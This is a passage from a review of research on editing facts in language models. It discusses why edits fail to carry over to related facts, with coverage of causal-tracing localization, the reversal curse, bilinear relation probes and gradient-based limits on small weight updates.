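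Edits can also make a model's answers about distant facts wrong. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that some previously correct answers became wrong up to five steps away from the updated fact, and that these errors extended further in larger models. Cohen and colleagues had found that larger models handle ripple effects better. The two findings are compatible because the older tests covered facts within two steps of the edit and mostly measured whether the right changes occurred.

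The way developers present a new fact during training affects how well a model can use it. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models on stories that put each new fact in context. Training on the bare facts gave clearly worse results, especially on questions that required using the fact. The study also compared story training with putting updates in the prompt. Prompt updates are easy to add and remove, but the model can't use an update that the system fails to retrieve, and retrieved updates can interfere with unrelated answers.

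### Where a fact is and where to edit it

If an edit replaces a stored fact, it should work best at the layer that stores the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how much each layer contributed to the answer, then applied ROME at different layers.

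Edits at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, worked slightly worse for facts that tracing located there (correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to lie outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but the edits still worked.

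Hase and colleagues found that ROME's success rate was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also did not predict success when they used other editing methods, models or measures of success. It did predict success in one variant of the task, in which the edit had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject, but the choice of layer still mattered far more than the tracing results.

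Edited facts may fail to carry over because the edit outweighs the old fact instead of replacing it. For example, a strong signal for "Paris" from layer 6 could outweigh a weaker signal for "Seattle" from layer 18. The old signal would remain, and another question could bring it out. These experiments can't confirm this, because they tested the edited fact and its rewordings but not its consequences. Tracing might still help choose a layer from which an edit spreads correctly.

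### Scoring both directions with one matrix

Models also fail on reversed questions without any editing. A model trained on "A is the parent of B" often can't infer that B is the child of A, a failure that Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse in 2023. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, argue that it depends on how a model represents relations. An LRE computes an object from a subject, but they instead score whether a subject s and an object o stand in a relation, using a matrix M:

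score = sᵀMo.

This score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in s when o is fixed and linear in o when s is fixed. Let Ann be (1, 0), let Bob be (0, 1), and let the matrix M for "husband" have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Then "Ann's husband is Bob" scores 1, and "Bob's husband is Ann" scores 0. Since sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs for any vectors s and o, the transposed matrix Mᵀ represents the reverse relation, "wife", without any further learning. Mᵀ has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and it gives "Bob's wife is Ann" a score of 1. Multiplying two matrices combines their relations, so the product of the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should identify someone's father.

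To see whether models learn this structure, Kim and colleagues trained 27 transformers with about 206 million parameters on an artificial dataset of 1,000 families of ten members each. For half the families, the data contained all 36 facts about husbands, wives, parents, children and siblings. For the other half, it left out the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, which the remaining facts imply. For example, if Ann's husband is Bob and Bob's son is Carl, then Carl's father is Bob.

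Every model learned the training facts perfectly, but whether it could infer the missing parents depended on weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small during training. With little weight decay, all the models failed. With more, some still failed, but others answered almost perfectly. The successful models had also seen both directions of each relation in the complete families. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to reverse facts, but it doesn't show that a model will do so when its training text gives only one direction.

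The researchers then compared three probes on the hidden states of the names, using families not used to fit the probes. In a model that could reverse facts, the bilinear probe's accuracy peaked above 95% in layers 6 to 9. LREs and fixed offsets stayed near or below one third, the score for guessing within the right family. Transposed matrices and products of matrices also worked well in those layers. In a model that couldn't reverse facts, all three probes did poorly on average.

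Some of the failing models had accurate LREs for particular relations, while the successful models did not. An accurate linear map from subject to object therefore doesn't mean that a model can use the relation in the other direction.

Kim and colleagues next edited 50 "husband" facts in each model by training the output matrix of a single MLP on each new fact, rather than using ROME. The edit succeeded almost every time, whether or not the model could reverse facts. Only the models that could reverse facts also updated the wife of the new husband, his children and the children's father. Across models, the bilinear probe's best accuracy explained 94% of the variation in how well edits spread.

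That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models mostly either learned to reverse facts or didn't, and any property that differed between the two groups would correlate strongly with how edits spread. Kim and colleagues did not test whether removing the bilinear structure from a successful model stopped edits from spreading, or look for the structure in models trained on ordinary text. They also found that edits spread best from layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the structure was clearest. Hase and colleagues likewise found that the layer where information was easiest to read was not the best one to edit.

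### What small updates would have to satisfy

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, ask whether small changes to the weights could ever guarantee that an edit reaches its logical consequences. They call the belief that such changes do so the linear propagation assumption. Let φ(q) be the gradient of the model's score for a statement q, which says how the score responds to a small change in each weight. If we change the weights by a small amount Δθ, the score changes by about φ(q) · Δθ. Their requirements must hold for every possible Δθ, so they become conditions on the gradients:

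- Negation: whatever raises the score of q must lower the score of "not q" equally, so φ(not q) = −φ(q).
- Converse: "Ann employs Bob" and "Bob works for Ann" must rise and fall together, so their gradients must be equal.
- Composition: the gradient for a statement that combines two facts must depend only on the gradients for those facts.

Unrelated facts must also remain independently adjustable.

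A model can meet the conditions for negation and converse if each gradient is a sum of products, each with one factor for the pair of people and one for the relation. In the simplest case, the pair (Ann, Bob) is +1 and (Bob, Ann) is −1, while "employs" is +1 and "works for" is −1. "Ann employs Bob" then gives 1 × 1 = 1, and "Bob works for Ann" also gives (−1) × (−1) = 1. Negating a relation reverses its sign, so "Ann doesn't employ Bob" gives 1 × (−1) = −1.

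Edited facts fail to carry over because of composition, in which one fact follows from several others combined. For example, if Ann has only one employer, "Ann's employer lives in Paris" follows from "Ann's employer is Bob and Bob lives in Paris", so the model has to handle the word "and". Under a further assumption, Chang and colleagues prove that the function that takes the gradients of two statements p and q and returns the gradient of "p and q" must be bilinear.

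If u = φ(p), then F(u, u) = u, because "p and p" means the same as p. Likewise, "not p and not p" means "not p", so F(−u, −u) = −u. But in a bilinear function the two minus signs cancel, so F(−u, −u) = F(u, u) = u. F(−u, −u) can equal both −u and u only if u = 0, in which case no small update can change the model's score for p.

The further assumption is that F preserves linear relationships between gradients. Chang and colleagues defend it by arguing that a combination of gradients that adds up to zero can't be detected through small updates, so "and" should not make it detectable. The gradients of p and "not p" always add up to zero, so under this assumption the gradients of "p and q" and "not p and q" must too, and no update can raise both scores. Suppose p is "Ann employs Bob" and q is "Bob lives in Paris". Learning that Bob lives in Paris should make both combined statements more likely,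 whether or not we think Ann employs him. A consistent reasoner would violate the assumption, so the proof is weaker evidence against editing than its conclusion suggests.

The theorem also covers only guarantees that hold for every direction of change. A well-chosen update might still work, and so might larger updates, for which the linear approximation fails. In Kim and colleagues' successful models, edits did carry over to facts that combine two relations, such as the new father of a woman's children. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bilinear structure in those models is in the hidden states rather than the gradients, and Kim and colleagues did not test negation.

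Current models don't meet even the condition for negation. For 410 facts, Chang and colleagues compared the gradient for completing a sentence such as "The capital of France is" with the gradient for giving the same word after "is not". The cosine similarity should have been −1, but it averaged 0.85 and 0.86 in two Qwen3 models and 0.62 in OLMo-3-7B. Some of this similarity probably comes from the shared answer. They measured gradients only in the last layer and the unembedding step, where raising the score of "Paris" requires much the same changes in both sentences.

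### Non-linearity or separate storage?

None of these studies measures how much of the failure each cause explains, but the evidence supports separate storage more than non-linearity. The two-dimensional memory failed on the reversed question although it was entirely linear. Kim and colleagues' successful and failing models had the same architecture, with the same non-linear functions. When Chang and colleagues tested the linear approximation on real updates to a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, it explained at least 98% of the variation in the actual changes for updates of length 0.01 or less, but only 19% at length 0.1. Non-linearity could therefore matter for large edits, but they did not measure how large ROME's or MEMIT's edits are on this scale.

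Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, provide more direct evidence about storage. They calculated the cosine similarity between the gradients of an edited fact and a related one, which is high if the same weights affect both. The higher the similarity, the better ROME and MEMIT edits carried over, with correlations of up to 0.85. When they edited a fact in English or Chinese and asked about it in the other language, the similarity was mostly near zero and the edits rarely carried over. When the similarity is zero, a small step along one gradient has no effect on the other fact, even in a perfectly linear model.

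But facts that should change differently can also share weights. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and they tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. Separate storage can't explain these errors, and it doesn't easily explain why Cohen and colleagues' models gave the old answer in only about a quarter of their failures. In many cases the edit changed the related answer, but incorrectly. Qin and colleagues also point out that their results are correlations.

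Failures on facts that combine several steps are the hardest to attribute to one cause. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that a model sometimes goes straight from the subject to the final answer without an intermediate one. If it has stored a direct link from Messi to the country where he lives, changing his team doesn't change that answer. If it works out the country from the team, the edit should carry over, unless the model fails at the second step, as models often do even without editing.

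Researchers could distinguish the causes by making each edit in small steps and checking the model's answers to related questions after each step. If those answers don't change even while the linear approximation holds, the related facts depend on different weights. If they first change in the right direction and go wrong only as the edit grows, the cause is non-linearity.
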